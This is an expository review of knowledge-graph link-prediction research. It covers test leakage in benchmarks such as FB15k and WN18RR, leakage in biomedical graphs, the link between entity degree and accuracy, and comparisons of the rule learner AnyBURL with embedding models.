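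A simple method that pairs every known head with every known tail also works for Cartesian products. Akrami and colleagues compared it with TransE on nine relations. The simple method had a higher MRR on five, TransE had a higher MRR on three, and they tied on one. For the relation between video games and their modes of play, the simple method scored 0.80 and TransE scored 0.42.

YAGO3-10, a larger dataset drawn from Wikipedia and WordNet, has a different leak. Its two largest relations, "is affiliated to" and "plays for", mostly link the same athletes to the same teams in the same direction. Akrami and colleagues found that 2,561 of its 5,000 test triples have a duplicate in training. Their simple rule ranked the right answer first 51.6% of the time, more often than any embedding model they tested. Rossi and colleagues thought the dataset was probably free of leakage because the inverse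 rule of Dettmers and colleagues did poorly on it, but an inverse rule would miss duplicates that run in the same direction.

### How far scores fall on the reduced datasets

Akrami and colleagues trained the same models on the original and reduced datasets, and ran each model with the same code on every dataset. The table gives the MRR. TuckER is an embedding model related to RESCAL, and AMIE is a program that finds logical rules in a graph.

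| Model | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.391 | 0.288 | 0.521 | 0.224 |
| DistMult | 0.423 | 0.238 | 0.759 | 0.371 |
| ComplEx | 0.516 | 0.249 | 0.902 | 0.398 |
| ConvE | 0.698 | 0.305 | 0.945 | 0.429 |
| RotatE | 0.791 | 0.337 | 0.950 | 0.476 |
| TuckER | 0.790 | 0.355 | 0.950 | 0.451 |
| AMIE | 0.797 | 0.308 | 0.940 | 0.357 |

The best models' scores fell by about half or more on both pairs of datasets. Leakage explains only part of this drop. On FB15k, ConvE scored 0.734 on test triples with a redundant counterpart and 0.454 on those without one. The lower score is still well above the 0.305 it got on FB15k-237. FB15k-237 also has 44% fewer training triples, and it excludes test pairs with any direct link, whether or not that link reveals the answer.

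Akrami and colleagues also concluded that the models developed after TransE had improved mainly on leaked questions. ComplEx was well ahead of TransE on FB15k but behind it on FB15k-237. Training probably explains part of this reversal, because ComplEx did much better on FB15k-237 when Sun and colleagues retrained it.

Individual FB15k questions provide more direct evidence. Of the questions on which a newer model beat TransE by Hits@1, between 91% and 95% had a reverse or duplicate triple in the training set, depending on the model. The share for all test questions is between 70% and 78%, so leaked facts account for a disproportionate part of the newer models' extra first places. When the comparison uses reciprocal rank instead, the figure for RotatE is 78%, hardly higher than the share for all questions. RotatE's advantage in rank was therefore not confined to leaked questions.

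The reduced datasets still have some of the same problems. WN18RR keeps three symmetric relations, and 1,052 of its 3,134 test triples, about a third, have their reverse in the training set. The simple rule gets 97.85% of the answers right on these three relations, so it reaches 34.8% on the whole dataset, only 8 percentage points behind the best embedding model. Rossi and colleagues note that 212 entities in the WN18RR test set never appear in training, so no model can reasonably predict the roughly 6.7% of test facts that involve them. FB15k-237 keeps some Cartesian product relations, including the one between travel destinations and months, on which TransE, ConvE and RotatE all have an MRR of 0.98.

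### Whether inverse questions are evidence of learning

Rossi and Matinata objected that the filtering for FB15k-237 removes a legitimate test. If X is the father of Y, then Y is a child of X, and a model that infers this has learned something about both relations. FB15k-237 cannot be used to test this inference because it excludes every test pair with a direct link in the training set. Toutanova and Chen acknowledged that such links could occur in real use. Akrami and colleagues gave the similar example of "place of birth" and "place of death", which are not redundant even though many people die where they were born.

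"Father of" and "child of" also differ from Freebase's reverse pairs. Every "father of" fact implies a "child of" fact, but the parent in a "child of" fact may be the mother. If half of the "child of" facts are about mothers, the shared pairs make up all of "father of" but only half of "child of". Half is below both the 80% and the 97% threshold, so a filter based on overlap alone would keep both relations. The rule against direct links removes the test question. So the objection is a good one against that rule, but much weaker against dropping "director of" from a dataset that keeps "directed by".

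Even for true reverse pairs, a correct answer is evidence that a model has learned which relations go together. But FB15k's test set has only 798 reverse relations, in roughly 400 pairs, and uses more than 41,000 questions to test them. A model that learns those pairings can score high without learning any other pattern, such as how to combine a birthplace with the country it is in.

A model does not even have to learn the direction of a relation. DistMult, which gives a triple and its reverse the same score, can answer the question about *A Room with a View* by using the same vector for "directed by" and "director of". Ignoring direction seldom hurts its rankings on FB15k, because a film is rarely a competing answer to a question about a director. On WN18 it hurts them considerably, because the heads and tails are all word senses. For example, "plant" is a hypernym, or more general term,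 for "flower", and "flower" is a hypernym of "sunflower". When the question is what "flower" is a hypernym of, DistMult will tend to rank "plant" highly along with "sunflower".

The scores fit this explanation. Trained with the same code, DistMult scored 54.1% Hits@1 on FB15k and ComplEx scored 59.5%. On WN18, they scored 75.2% and 93.7%. Leaked questions can thus distinguish a model that represents direction from one that cannot, which supports Rossi and Matinata's view that such questions have some value. But the simple rule scored 96.4% on WN18, so ComplEx's result shows at most that it learned to reverse triples about as well as a lookup does.

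High scores on the original datasets are therefore evidence that a model has learned inversion, but poor evidence that it has any wider grasp of relations. A separate score for inverse questions would preserve the evidence about inversion. Scores on FB15k-237 are much lower but more informative about that wider grasp. TuckER scores 0.355 there, about 0.12 above popularity ranking, and reversing triples cannot explain the difference because it almost never finds the right answer on that dataset.

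### Leakage in biomedical graphs

Researchers now use link prediction to look for new uses for existing drugs, and the same problems have reappeared in their graphs. *VITAGRAPH* (Madeddu, De Carlo and colleagues, 2025) examines the Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph, which combines six large databases and findings from the research literature into 5.9 million triples. Because the databases have no common naming system, the same interaction can appear under several relation names, and the same drug or disease as several entities.

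Madeddu and colleagues split the facts for three prediction tasks at random and checked for three kinds of overlap between the training and test sets: identical or reversed triples, the same interaction under another relation name, and the same entity under another identifier.

| Task | Leaked share, training to test |
|---|---|
| Interactions between proteins | 65.5% |
| Drug repurposing (links between compounds and genes) | 18.7% |
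| Side effects of compounds | none |

The side-effect facts all came from one database, so they could not duplicate facts from another source. These ratios of leaked facts don't measure how much the leakage raised scores. Madeddu and colleagues removed 842,262 duplicate rows and trained graph neural networks on the original and cleaned graphs, but the results varied too much between runs to compare. On protein interactions in the original graph, for example, one model's MRR was 0.245 with a standard deviation of 0.263.

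Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on scores more directly in *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage on the performance of knowledge graph embedding models*. Their main dataset was ShepherdKG, a graph of over 5 million triples for diagnosing rare diseases. It had no pairs of relations that met the 80% overlap test, but a common step in preparing data for embedding models created some. Interactions between proteins, and similarities between drugs or between diseases, have no direction, so researchers often add a reversed copy of each triple under a new relation name. If they then split the data at random, many test triples have their reversed copies in the training set.

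Brière and colleagues trained models on a random split and on a split with the copies of test triples removed from the training set. ANALOGY and HolE are multiplicative models like ComplEx.

| Model | MRR, random split | MRR, copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| ANALOGY | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| HolE | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| TransE | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Leakage changed which of these models looked best: ComplEx led on the random split and RESCAL on the controlled one. It had a much larger effect on predictions of similarity between diseases. ComplEx and ANALOGY reached an MRR of up to 0.6 with the copies present and fell below 0.1 without them, so nearly all of their apparent success on this relation came from leakage. The overall scores of graph neural networks that compute each entity's vector from its direct neighbours changed by at most 0.006, and the best of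 these networks scored 0.46 without leakage. Brière and colleagues found the same general pattern on two other biomedical graphs.

Several of the same researchers have since built these checks into software. *KGATE* (Loire, Brière and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for training embedding models that looks for duplicate, reverse duplicate and Cartesian product relations, with a default threshold of 80%. For duplicates and reverse duplicates, the library removes the counterparts of validation and test triples from the training set but still counts them as true when it filters the rankings. For Cartesian products, it puts all of a relation's triples with the same head, or the same tail, into the same set. Of the five other libraries whose checks the paper compares, two check only for exact duplicates and three have no check.

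The KGATE procedure compares relations, so it would not detect one drug stored under two identifiers, as in the Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph. Leakage can also depend on how researchers later use the vectors. The study *Artemis* uses them to predict which genes are promising drug targets, so it first removes every link between known target genes and drugs. Otherwise the vectors could already contain the answers that the second model is supposed to predict.

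Removing redundant facts does not guarantee that a test score will carry over to real use. Brière and colleagues collected a separate set of drug treatments for rare diseases from Orphanet, a rare-disease database, and deleted any that were already in their graph, ShepherdKG. RESCAL ranked the correct answer in the top ten for 46% of the treatments held out from ShepherdKG, but for only 3.1% of 829 treatments from Orphanet. The Orphanet drugs and diseases had fewer links in the training data, which may explain part of the drop.

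Brière and colleagues also tested whether models were relying on degree alone. They shuffled which diseases were paired with which drugs, keeping the number of treatments for each drug and disease the same. RESCAL's MRR on treatments in ShepherdKG fell from 0.27 to 0.02, so degree could not account for its original score. But on BioKG, one of the other two graphs, a graph neural network's MRR fell only from 0.54 to 0.50. The shuffled pairs no longer had any medical meaning, so the network must have been using some regularity that survived the shuffle, which Brière and colleagues suggest could include degree and other features of the graph's structure. The same type of network, trained on the unshuffled graph, scored 0.002 on the Orphanet treatments.

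## Which test questions the models get right

An MRR is an average over thousands of questions, so two models with the same score may do well on different ones. In 2020 Rossi and Matinata asked directly whether models of this kind were learning relations, and broke down the scores of TransE and DistMult by the degree of the correct answer. Later studies have sorted questions by how often the answer occurs with the relation, how many other answers there are, and what paths join the two entities. Most of this work is observational, with researchers looking for what a trained model's correct answers have in common.

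### Accuracy and degree

Rossi and Matinata found that fewer than 15% of the entities in the standard benchmarks account for over 80% of the facts. Because researchers usually split the facts at random, entities that are common in the training set are also common in the test set. *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (2025) reports that the two sets have very similar degree distributions.

On FB15k, TransE and DistMult both ranked the correct answer better the higher its degree in the training set, up to a degree of about 1,000. Their overall Hits@10 was nearly the same, at 75.7% for TransE and 74.0% for DistMult, but DistMult did better on low-degree entities and TransE did better on the few with a very high degree. Both models' scores fell when Rossi and Matinata skipped the questions whose answers had the highest degrees.

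They also worked out what share of entities supplies 80% of a model's Hits@10. On FB15k, the share was 24.1% for TransE and 28.5% for DistMult, compared with only 9.87% and 11.6% on WN18. They concluded that a model can score well by concentrating on a small number of well-connected entities.

However, these percentages partly reflect the test set. Even a predictor that was equally good at every question would get most of its hits from the entities that most questions are about. WN18 has only 10,000 test questions, so at most 24% of its 40,943 entities can be answers. If the percentages are of all the entities in the dataset, 9.87% is less extreme than it looks.

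Moon and colleagues found the same dependence on popularity in 2026. They compared RotatE with RNNLogic, a model that learns logical rules. RotatE had the higher MRR in most popularity groups, but RNNLogic's was higher overall. They also compared TuckER with another rule-learning model, pLogicNet, on FB15k-237, using one question from each of four popularity groups. From the most popular group to the least, TuckER ranked the correct answers 2nd, 15th, 18th and 50th, while pLogicNet ranked them 5th, 6th, 7th and 20th. Four hand-picked questions are weak evidence, but pLogicNet also overtook TuckER on the full test set when Moon and colleagues gave rare answers much more weight.

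### Isolated entities and a puzzling retraining result

Rossi and Matinata suggested that popular entities are easy to predict because their vectors are isolated. In TransE trained on FB15k, entities with a higher degree tended to lie farther from their three nearest neighbours. On this view, the United States has few close neighbours, while Washington and New York are close to each other and to many other entities. For the question (Washington, capital of, ?), even an inaccurate step from Washington's vector may land nearest to the United States. To answer (United States, capital, ?), the step has to be accurate enough to distinguish Washington from New York.

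If this is right, a correct answer of "United States" is weak evidence that the model has learned what the relation means, because many different relation vectors would have produced the same answer. The measured distances fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that isolation causes the better ranks.

Rossi and Matinata then removed the best-connected entities from both the training and test sets of FB15k and retrained TransE. The model's scores rose, even though it had done best on the entities they removed.

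| Entities removed | Hits@10 | MRR | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.7% | 0.49 | 70 |
| top 10 | 76.6% | 0.49 | 66 |
| top 25 | 78.2% | 0.50 | 64 |
| top 100 | 80.6% | 0.53 | 68 |

They read this as a sign of overfitting to the popular entities. Without those entities, training may have placed the others in better positions.

Rossi and Matinata also conceded a simpler explanation for the rise in Hits@10, which is that the test itself changed. The test fact (Irène, nationality, France) produces an easy question (what is Irène's nationality?) and a hard one (who has French nationality?). Removing France removes both, so the retrained model faced fewer hard questions about the neighbours of popular entities. Scoring the original model on the reduced test set would have distinguished the two explanations, but they don't report that score. The rise in Hits@10 is therefore poor evidence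 of overfitting.

Their models also used settings close to a software toolkit's defaults, with little tuning for each dataset. DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 was only 0.139, compared with 0.313 in the later study by Rossi and colleagues. The contrast between DistMult on rare entities and TransE on popular ones might disappear with better training. The finding that accuracy generally rises with degree is more secure, because later studies found the same in many other models.

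### Source peers, target peers and path support

In the later study, Rossi and colleagues trained 16 embedding models and AnyBURL, a rule-learning program, on five datasets. They used published settings where these existed and tuned the rest by hand. For each test fact, they counted two kinds of alternatives to its entities instead of measuring degree.

- **Source peers** are the other entities that could take the place of the one given in the question, according to the training set.
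- **Target peers** are the other known answers to the question.

In the Curie family graph, the answer to the question (Frédéric, nationality, ?) is France. Its source peers are Marie, Pierre and Irène, because the training facts list all three as French. It has no target peers, because the graph lists no other nationality for Frédéric. In the reverse question, (?, nationality, France), the same three people are target peers and there are no source peers.

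In nearly every case, Hits@1 was higher for questions with more source peers, and it was often lower for questions with more target peers. Both patterns were clearest on FB15k and FB15k-237 and much weaker on WN18RR, where over 60% of the questions have no source peers or no target peers.

The number of source peers is how often the correct answer occurs with the relation in training, which popularity ranking also counts. So the embedding models did best on the questions that suit popularity ranking. The effect of target peers is less obvious, because the filter removes other known answers before ranking. Rossi and colleagues suggest that many valid answers interfere with a model's predictions. In *The Role of Graph Topology*, Cattaneo, Bonner and colleagues (2024) instead point to a flaw in the test. A question with many known answers probably has other correct answers that the graph lacks.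 The filter cannot remove these, so the expected answer can drop in the ranking when a model correctly places them above it.

Rossi and colleagues' third measure, relational path support, takes relation names into account. It measures how typical the paths between two entities are of the relation in the test fact. A path here is a sequence of up to three relations, such as "born in, located in". The weighting method comes from text search, where a word gets more weight if it is frequent in one document and rare in others. In this measure, relations replace documents and paths replace words.

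In their example, Harry was born in a city in Canada, and this is the only path from him to Canada. The graph has four relations. Among the paths that accompany "nationality" facts, two out of three go through the birthplace. This path also occurs with one other relation, so its weight for "nationality" is ⅔ × log₁₀(4/2) = 0.20. The remaining path, through "works in", occurs with "nationality" alone and has the weight ⅓ × log₁₀(4/1) = 0.20. The support for (Harry, nationality, Canada) is the cosine similarity between Harry's paths and these weights, meaning how nearly the two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

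0.20 / √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.71

The support for (Harry, works in, Canada) is only 0.45, because the birthplace path is less characteristic of "works in".

Almost all the models had a higher Hits@1 on facts with more path support. When Rossi and colleagues counted only paths of one or two steps, this correlation grew stronger on FB15k and WN18, which fits the many reversed facts in those datasets. It grew weaker on the other three datasets, so three-step paths were also associated with correct answers there. Rossi and colleagues took this as proof that the models benefit from longer patterns, even though most of the models train on one triple at a time.

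Path support is closer to relation semantics than degree is, because it depends on which relations form the path. But the analysis does not compare questions with equal numbers of peers, and facts with strong path support may differ in other ways too. Path support alone is also a weak predictor on the harder datasets. When Rossi and colleagues ranked candidates by it, using paths of up to two steps and samples of 512 test facts, the MRR was 0.94 on WN18 and 0.56 on FB15k, but 0.38 on WN18RR and 0.15 on FB15k-237. TuckER scored 0.35 on the full FB15k-237 test set, so most of its success there must have come from something this measure does not capture.

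### How often the answer occurs with the relation

Source peers and degree tend to rise together, since an entity with many facts usually has many facts of any one kind. Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*. When the answer to a nationality question was "France", for example, they counted the training triples with France as the tail of "nationality" and, separately, those with France as the tail of any other relation. They then held one count within a narrow range and varied the other.

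On FB15k-237, TuckER's accuracy depended mainly on how often the answer occurred with the question's relation in training. When that count was held constant, the number of other links to the answer made little difference. The degree of the entity given in the question also mattered much less than the degree of the answer. The table shows TuckER's MRR by how often the answer occurred with the relation.

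| Occurrences with the relation | FB15k-237 | NELL-995 | CoDEx-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.104 | 0.370 | 0.100 |
| 1–9 | 0.147 | 0.582 | 0.083 |
| 10–49 | 0.385 | 0.692 | 0.352 |
| 50 or more | 0.714 | 0.906 | 0.639 |

ConvE showed much the same pattern. Shomer and colleagues left out WN18RR because most of its entities have a degree of three or less.

The top row is evidence that the models do more than count answers. When an answer has never occurred with the relation, popularity ranking ties it with every other entity that hasn't, usually thousands, so popularity ranking's MRR is close to zero. On such questions, TuckER reached 0.370 in NELL-995 and about 0.1 in the other two graphs. It must have used other information, although that could be as simple as the distance between the entities.

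Shomer and colleagues also tried to improve the models' predictions of rare answers. Repeating the relevant training triples gave almost no benefit on FB15k-237. For answers with one to nine occurrences, TuckER's MRR went from 0.147 to 0.143. A method that blends the vectors of a rare triple with those of another triple with the same tail did slightly better, at 0.156. Both scores are far below the 0.714 for common answers. Repetition adds training on rare answers without adding new facts, so its failure suggests that too little training is not the main problem. This is weak evidence, because repetition also slightly lowered the overall score and may have disrupted training.

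### More evidence or a higher default score

A correlation between degree and accuracy has at least two possible explanations. Well-connected entities may supply more evidence about relations. If the training set lists 500 people as French, along with their birthplaces and spouses, a model has 500 examples of what goes with French nationality. Alternatively, training may have just raised France's score for every question about nationality. In both cases, the model will do well when the answer is France. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to look at questions for which France is wrong, or change the number of links without adding useful evidence.

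Cattaneo and colleagues trained TransE, DistMult, RotatE and a newer model, TripleRE, on five biomedical graphs and FB15k-237, then examined their wrong answers. Entities with more incoming links of the relation in question tended to appear more often among the top 100 candidates when they were not correct answers, which suggests that the models score these entities higher by default. However, some of these "wrong" answers may be true facts missing from the graph, and popular entities could well have more of those.

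In *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021) predicted which genes are associated with a disease, mainly using the TransE model and the Hetionet graph. For all 137 diseases, genes with a higher degree tended to get higher scores. On held-out facts, the correct gene ranked in the top ten 11.8% of the time if its degree was over 1,000, and 1.2% of the time if it was under 200. For diseases with few known links, many well-connected genes with no recorded association with the disease outranked genes whose association was in the training set.

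Bonner and colleagues then took TRG, a gene with a single link, which TransE had ranked last for both breast cancer and a rare eye disease. They gave it random links that joined the right types of entity but had no biological meaning, and retrained the model. In one version the new links went only to other diseases, and in another they went to genes, compounds and parts of the body. With enough random links, TRG became one of the top candidates for both diseases. Because the links contained no real evidence about either disease, this result supports a default preference much more strongly than any correlation does.

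The gene UBC shows the same effect without tampering. It has nearly 10,000 links in Hetionet, almost all to other genes and only one to a disease, yet TransE ranked it in the top 100 for every disease. Bonner and colleagues consider UBC a poor drug target because interfering with it would disrupt many vital processes.

TransE had still learned which type of entity the relation requires, since it clearly separated genes from all other entities when predicting what a disease is associated with. It seems to have made less use of more specific evidence. Genes that also had a link recording that the disease raises or lowers their activity ranked hardly any higher than other genes of similar degree.

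RESCAL's score on ShepherdKG collapsed when Brière and colleagues shuffled the drug–disease pairs, so degree does not explain that score either. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Complexity via Semantic, Spectral, and Structural Metrics* (2025) supports the explanation based on evidence. It found that a higher average degree went with a higher MRR, and attributed this to the many overlapping clues in a dense neighbourhood.

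Adding facts to a graph does not always improve predictions, even though well-connected entities are easier to predict within a single graph. PharMeBINet is a biomedical graph that extends Hetionet with data from other sources. Cattaneo and colleagues compared models trained on the two graphs, using the same test facts and candidates for eight relations. The models trained on the smaller Hetionet did consistently better, even with vectors of the same size and even for relations where PharMeBINet had far more examples.

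### Patterns around individual facts

Cattaneo and colleagues also asked whether logical patterns make facts easier to predict. They found no clear connection when they averaged over whole graphs or whole relations. They suggest this is because patterns and degrees vary too much within a relation, so they compared individual facts with similar degrees.

For entities with few links, all the models did better when a two-step path joined the head to the tail. Cattaneo and colleagues call this pattern composition, but their definition accepts any two relations in the path. A path from a person to a country counts whether it goes through the person's birthplace or through a friend who went there on holiday. The models may therefore do better because the two entities are close together in the graph. This explanation is more plausible because DistMult also did better, even though its formula cannot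 represent composition.

Facts were also usually easier to predict when the training set contained the same pair of entities in reverse or under another relation. TransE was the exception. It did badly on symmetric facts even when it had trained on the reversed copy, as its formula would suggest. DistMult did better than average on these facts. When the reversed copy was missing from training, symmetry made facts harder to predict. Rossi and colleagues had seen an extreme case on FB15k-237, where the filter against direct links rules out reversed copies. Every model did very badly on symmetric relations there.

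### Predicting a model's score from graph structure

Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan (2024) concluded in *TWIG* that embedding models learn only graph structure and no "latent semantics", the boldest claim from this line of work. They trained ComplEx on UMLS, a medical graph with 135 entities, using 1,215 combinations of training settings. They then built a small neural network, TWIG, to predict the results from the settings and simple counts for each question, such as the degrees of the entities and the frequency of the relation. TWIG explained 86% of the variation in MRR between combinations.

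The experiment does not support this conclusion. Every run used the same graph and questions, so the structural counts were identical, and only the settings can explain why one run had a higher MRR than another. TWIG also did not learn which questions ComplEx answered correctly. It was trained to match the overall spread of ranks and the MRR, regardless of which question received which rank.

Sardina and colleagues chose this target because the ranks of individual questions barely correlated between runs that differed only in their random starting point, even though the MRRs correlated at over 0.99. Some of the settings probably allowed very little learning, which may partly explain the weak correlation. But if well-trained models vary in the same way, a single run doesn't reliably show which questions a model can answer.

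*Extending TWIG* (2024) applied the method to graphs that TWIG had not trained on, where the structural counts do vary, and again predicted ComplEx's overall performance accurately. It does not establish which features of the graphs made this possible. Identifying them would not rule out relation semantics either, since symmetry and composition are also regularities in a graph's structure.

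## Rule-based predictors compared with embeddings

A rule learner predicts missing facts from explicit patterns, so anyone can check why it ranked an answer first. If it scores as well as an embedding model on a benchmark, short, readable patterns are enough to reach that score. If it scores lower, the questions it gets wrong may show what else the embedding model has learned.

### How AnyBURL learns and applies rules

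AnyBURL is a rule learner from the University of Mannheim. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, in *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe it as a loop that runs until a time limit:

1. Sample a path. AnyBURL picks a training triple, such as (Pierre Curie, nationality, France), and walks at random from one of its entities. The walk might go from Pierre to Paris by "born in", then to France by "city in".
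2. Generalise it. Replacing the entities with variables gives the rule "if X was born in A, and A is a city in Y, then X has nationality Y". A walk that stops at Paris can give a rule that keeps some of the names: "if X was born in Paris, then X has nationality France".
3. Estimate the rule's confidence. This is the number of its predictions that the training set contains, divided by the number of all its predictions. On large graphs, AnyBURL estimates it from a sample.
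4. Store the rule if it is good enough. By default, it must make at least two correct predictions.

Three of the rules that AnyBURL could learn from the Curie family graph are:

| Rule | Predictions | Correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X married to A, A has nationality Y → X has nationality Y | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| X born in Paris → X has nationality France | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| X born in A, A is a city in Y → X has nationality Y | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

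The birthplace rule's two "wrong" predictions are that Marie was Polish and Frédéric was French. Both are true but missing from the graph, so counting them as errors underestimates the rule's accuracy.

To answer a question, AnyBURL gives each candidate the confidence of the strongest rule that predicts it. If two candidates tie, it compares their second-strongest rules, and so on. For (Marie Curie, nationality, ?), the three rules produce this ranking:

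| Place | Candidate | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | 1.00 | Pierre was French |
| 2 | Poland | 0.50 | Warsaw is in Poland |
| – | the other six entities | none | no rule predicts them |

The filter removes France as a known answer, so Poland gets a rank of 1. Popularity ranking gave it a rank of 4.

AnyBURL also has rules with no conditions, which record how often each answer occurs with a relation. According to the University of Mannheim's *AnyBURL* page, the current version multiplies the confidence of these rules by 0.01. They therefore matter mainly when no stronger rule applies, but they still give AnyBURL a way to rank answers by popularity.

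### Test questions sorted by rule

*Fine-grained Evaluation of Rule- and Embedding-based Systems for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Meilicke, Fink and colleagues, 2018) uses rules to sort the test questions. The researchers kept the one-step and two-step rules with a confidence of at least 0.5 from RuleN, an earlier rule learner from Mannheim. They grouped each question by the most confident rule that predicted the correct answer. The table shows Hits@1 for each group on FB15k.

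| Kind of rule | Share of questions | RuleN | HolE | RESCAL | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 7.2% | 99.2% | 4.6% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Equivalence, including inverses | 60.0% | 94.0% | 48.4% | 30.8% | 3.9% |
| Subsumption (a country's capital is a city in it) | 6.8% | 83.1% | 50.5% | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| Two-step path | 7.3% | 53.6% | 17.9% | 28.8% | 1.9% |
| None of these | 18.4% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 15.8% | 2.7% |

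RuleN's high scores in the first four rows partly result from the sorting, because a question enters those rows only if one of RuleN's stronger rules finds the answer. But that doesn't explain why the embedding models so often failed to put an easy answer first. For symmetric relations, TransE always ranked the entity in the question above everything else, as it would if the relation vector were near zero. The correct answer was usually close behind, which is why TransE's Hits@10 for this group was 85.2%.

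On questions that none of these rules covered, the gap between RuleN and TransE nearly disappeared, with Hits@10 of 48.0% and 47.9%. Such questions make up only 6.1% of WN18 but 86% of FB15k-237, where TransE did slightly better on them than RuleN, at 40.5% to 37.6%.

A rule learner can also score well without finding a meaningful pattern. When Meilicke's group combined RuleN with the other systems, RuleN received a high weight for the nationality relation, but many of its rules for that relation just recorded how common each nationality was.

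The embedding scores are also out of date. Sun and colleagues retrained TransE and got much better results on FB15k, and by 2021 the best Hits@10 scores on FB15k-237 had risen from about 43% to between 50% and 55%.

### Strong rules and weak clues

Meilicke, Betz and Stuckenschmidt (2021), in *Why a Naive Way to Combine Symbolic and Latent Knowledge Base Completion*, repeated the comparison with AnyBURL and better-trained embedding models. On WN18RR, AnyBURL had an MRR of 0.497 and beat all six embedding models, the best of which was ComplEx at 0.475. On FB15k-237, AnyBURL scored 0.332 and beat only TransE. The best model was a simplified version of HittER, a transformer, at 0.361. On CoDEx-L, the largest CoDEx benchmark, AnyBURL scored 0.314, second to the same transformer at 0.322.

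AnyBURL's scores have hardly changed since. The University of Mannheim lists 0.499, 0.332 and 0.314 for the current version on the same three benchmarks, after 17 minutes of learning. Betz and colleagues report that AnyBURL beat the best previous results on two much larger graphs, Wikidata5M and the full Freebase, and took less time.

To find out why the systems differ, Meilicke and colleagues looked at individual questions. One question was which place contains the Australian city of Darwin. The training data included the facts that the Northern Territory contains Darwin and that Australia contains the Northern Territory. AnyBURL used a three-step rule to rank Australia first, with a confidence of 0.659. ComplEx ranked six Australian states above Australia. Meilicke and colleagues suggest that ComplEx had in effect replaced the Northern Territory with similar places.

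Another question asked which festival had shown the film *Metropolis*. Both systems ranked the correct answer low, AnyBURL at 18th and ComplEx at 25th. But AnyBURL's first 23 candidates were all film festivals, while ComplEx ranked "electric guitar" 33rd, ahead of some plausible answers. There was so little evidence that the random vectors from the start of training may still have affected ComplEx's ranking.

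Embedding models did better than AnyBURL on the question of where the physicist Michael Fisher worked. The correct answer was King's College, and AnyBURL had two main rules that predicted it, each with a confidence of about 8%. One was that people work where they studied, and the other was that people who worked at Leiden University also worked at King's College. AnyBURL uses only the strongest rule unless there is a tie, so having both helped little, and King's College came tenth. ComplEx and most of the other embedding models ranked it in the top five.

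Meilicke and colleagues then removed the two relevant facts about Fisher from the training data and retrained two of the models six times for each version. The table gives the average rank of King's College.

| Fact removed | ComplEx | Simplified HittER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Fisher studied at King's College | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Fisher worked at Leiden | 31 | 44 |
| Both | 68 | 97 |

The ranks varied a lot between runs, but both models clearly relied on the same facts as AnyBURL's rules and did better when they had both facts. If the two rules were independent, their combined confidence would be 1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.15, about the same as the confidence of the strongest rule for any competing employer.

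Because AnyBURL's rules overlap, it does not combine their confidences as if they were independent. Betz and colleagues give the example of two rules for predicting that someone speaks English. The rule for people who live in London has a confidence of 0.82, and the rule for people who live in the UK has 0.81. Assuming independence gives 0.97, although the second rule adds almost nothing for a Londoner. In earlier tests of AnyBURL, this method did worse on every dataset than using only the strongest rule.

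The advantage of embedding models therefore seems to be that they can add up many weak clues, which AnyBURL's ranking method cannot do. Adding up clues does not require a deeper grasp of relations, however. In the Fisher example, the most important clue was an association between two particular universities, which has little to do with what "employer" means.

### Why combining them helps

Meilicke and colleagues combined the two approaches with a weighted average:

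combined score = β × AnyBURL's confidence + (1 − β) × the embedding model's score

They first rescaled the embedding scores to the range of AnyBURL's confidences. They used the validation set to choose β, between 0 and 1, separately for each relation and for head and tail questions. Only AnyBURL's top 100 candidates could appear in the final ranking. The table shows the MRR of each embedding model alone, after removing candidates outside this top 100, and after the full combination.

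| Model | FB15k-237: alone | filtered | combined | WN18RR: alone | filtered | combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.354 | 0.228 | 0.422 | 0.503 |
| ComplEx | 0.347 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.475 | 0.490 | 0.506 |
| RESCAL | 0.355 | 0.360 | 0.368 | 0.467 | 0.486 | 0.505 |
| Simplified HittER | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.374 | 0.469 | 0.486 | 0.503 |

Every combination in the table beat both of its parts. Rules supply longer patterns and remove candidates without support, while the embedding model improves the ranking of the candidates that remain. Removing unsupported candidates alone accounted for a quarter to a half of the typical gain.

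The filter's success shows only that removing candidates outside AnyBURL's top 100 helped more than it hurt on average. It does not establish Meilicke and colleagues' conclusion that embedding models cannot detect anything outside AnyBURL's types of rules. Frequency rules and thousands of weak associations can also put a candidate in the top 100, and an embedding model might rank that candidate first for a reason that no rule captures.

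The results for NBFNet, which scores candidates from the paths that reach them, are more mixed. In *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules*, Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2023) compared it with AnyBURL on test graphs whose entities were all new. They tried to remove two of AnyBURL's handicaps by using a small graph neural network to combine the evidence from about five of the strongest rule applications for each candidate, and NBFNet to rank the candidates that no rule predicted. The table gives the MRR on two benchmarks, using the first of four versions of each.

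| Method | FB15k-237 v1 | WN18RR v1 |
|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | 0.355 | 0.391 |
| Network combines the rules | 0.370 | 0.681 |
| NBFNet also ranks the other candidates | 0.444 | 0.685 |
| NBFNet alone | 0.454 | 0.702 |

On WN18RR, combining weak rules closed nearly the whole gap with NBFNet. On FB15k-237, most of NBFNet's gain came from candidates that no rule predicted, so it was using something outside the learned rules. That may not be anything sophisticated, since rules that name particular entities are useless on a graph of new entities, and AnyBURL had only ten seconds to learn the rest. Combining rules worked less well on NELL-995, where many of the learned rules were nonsense.

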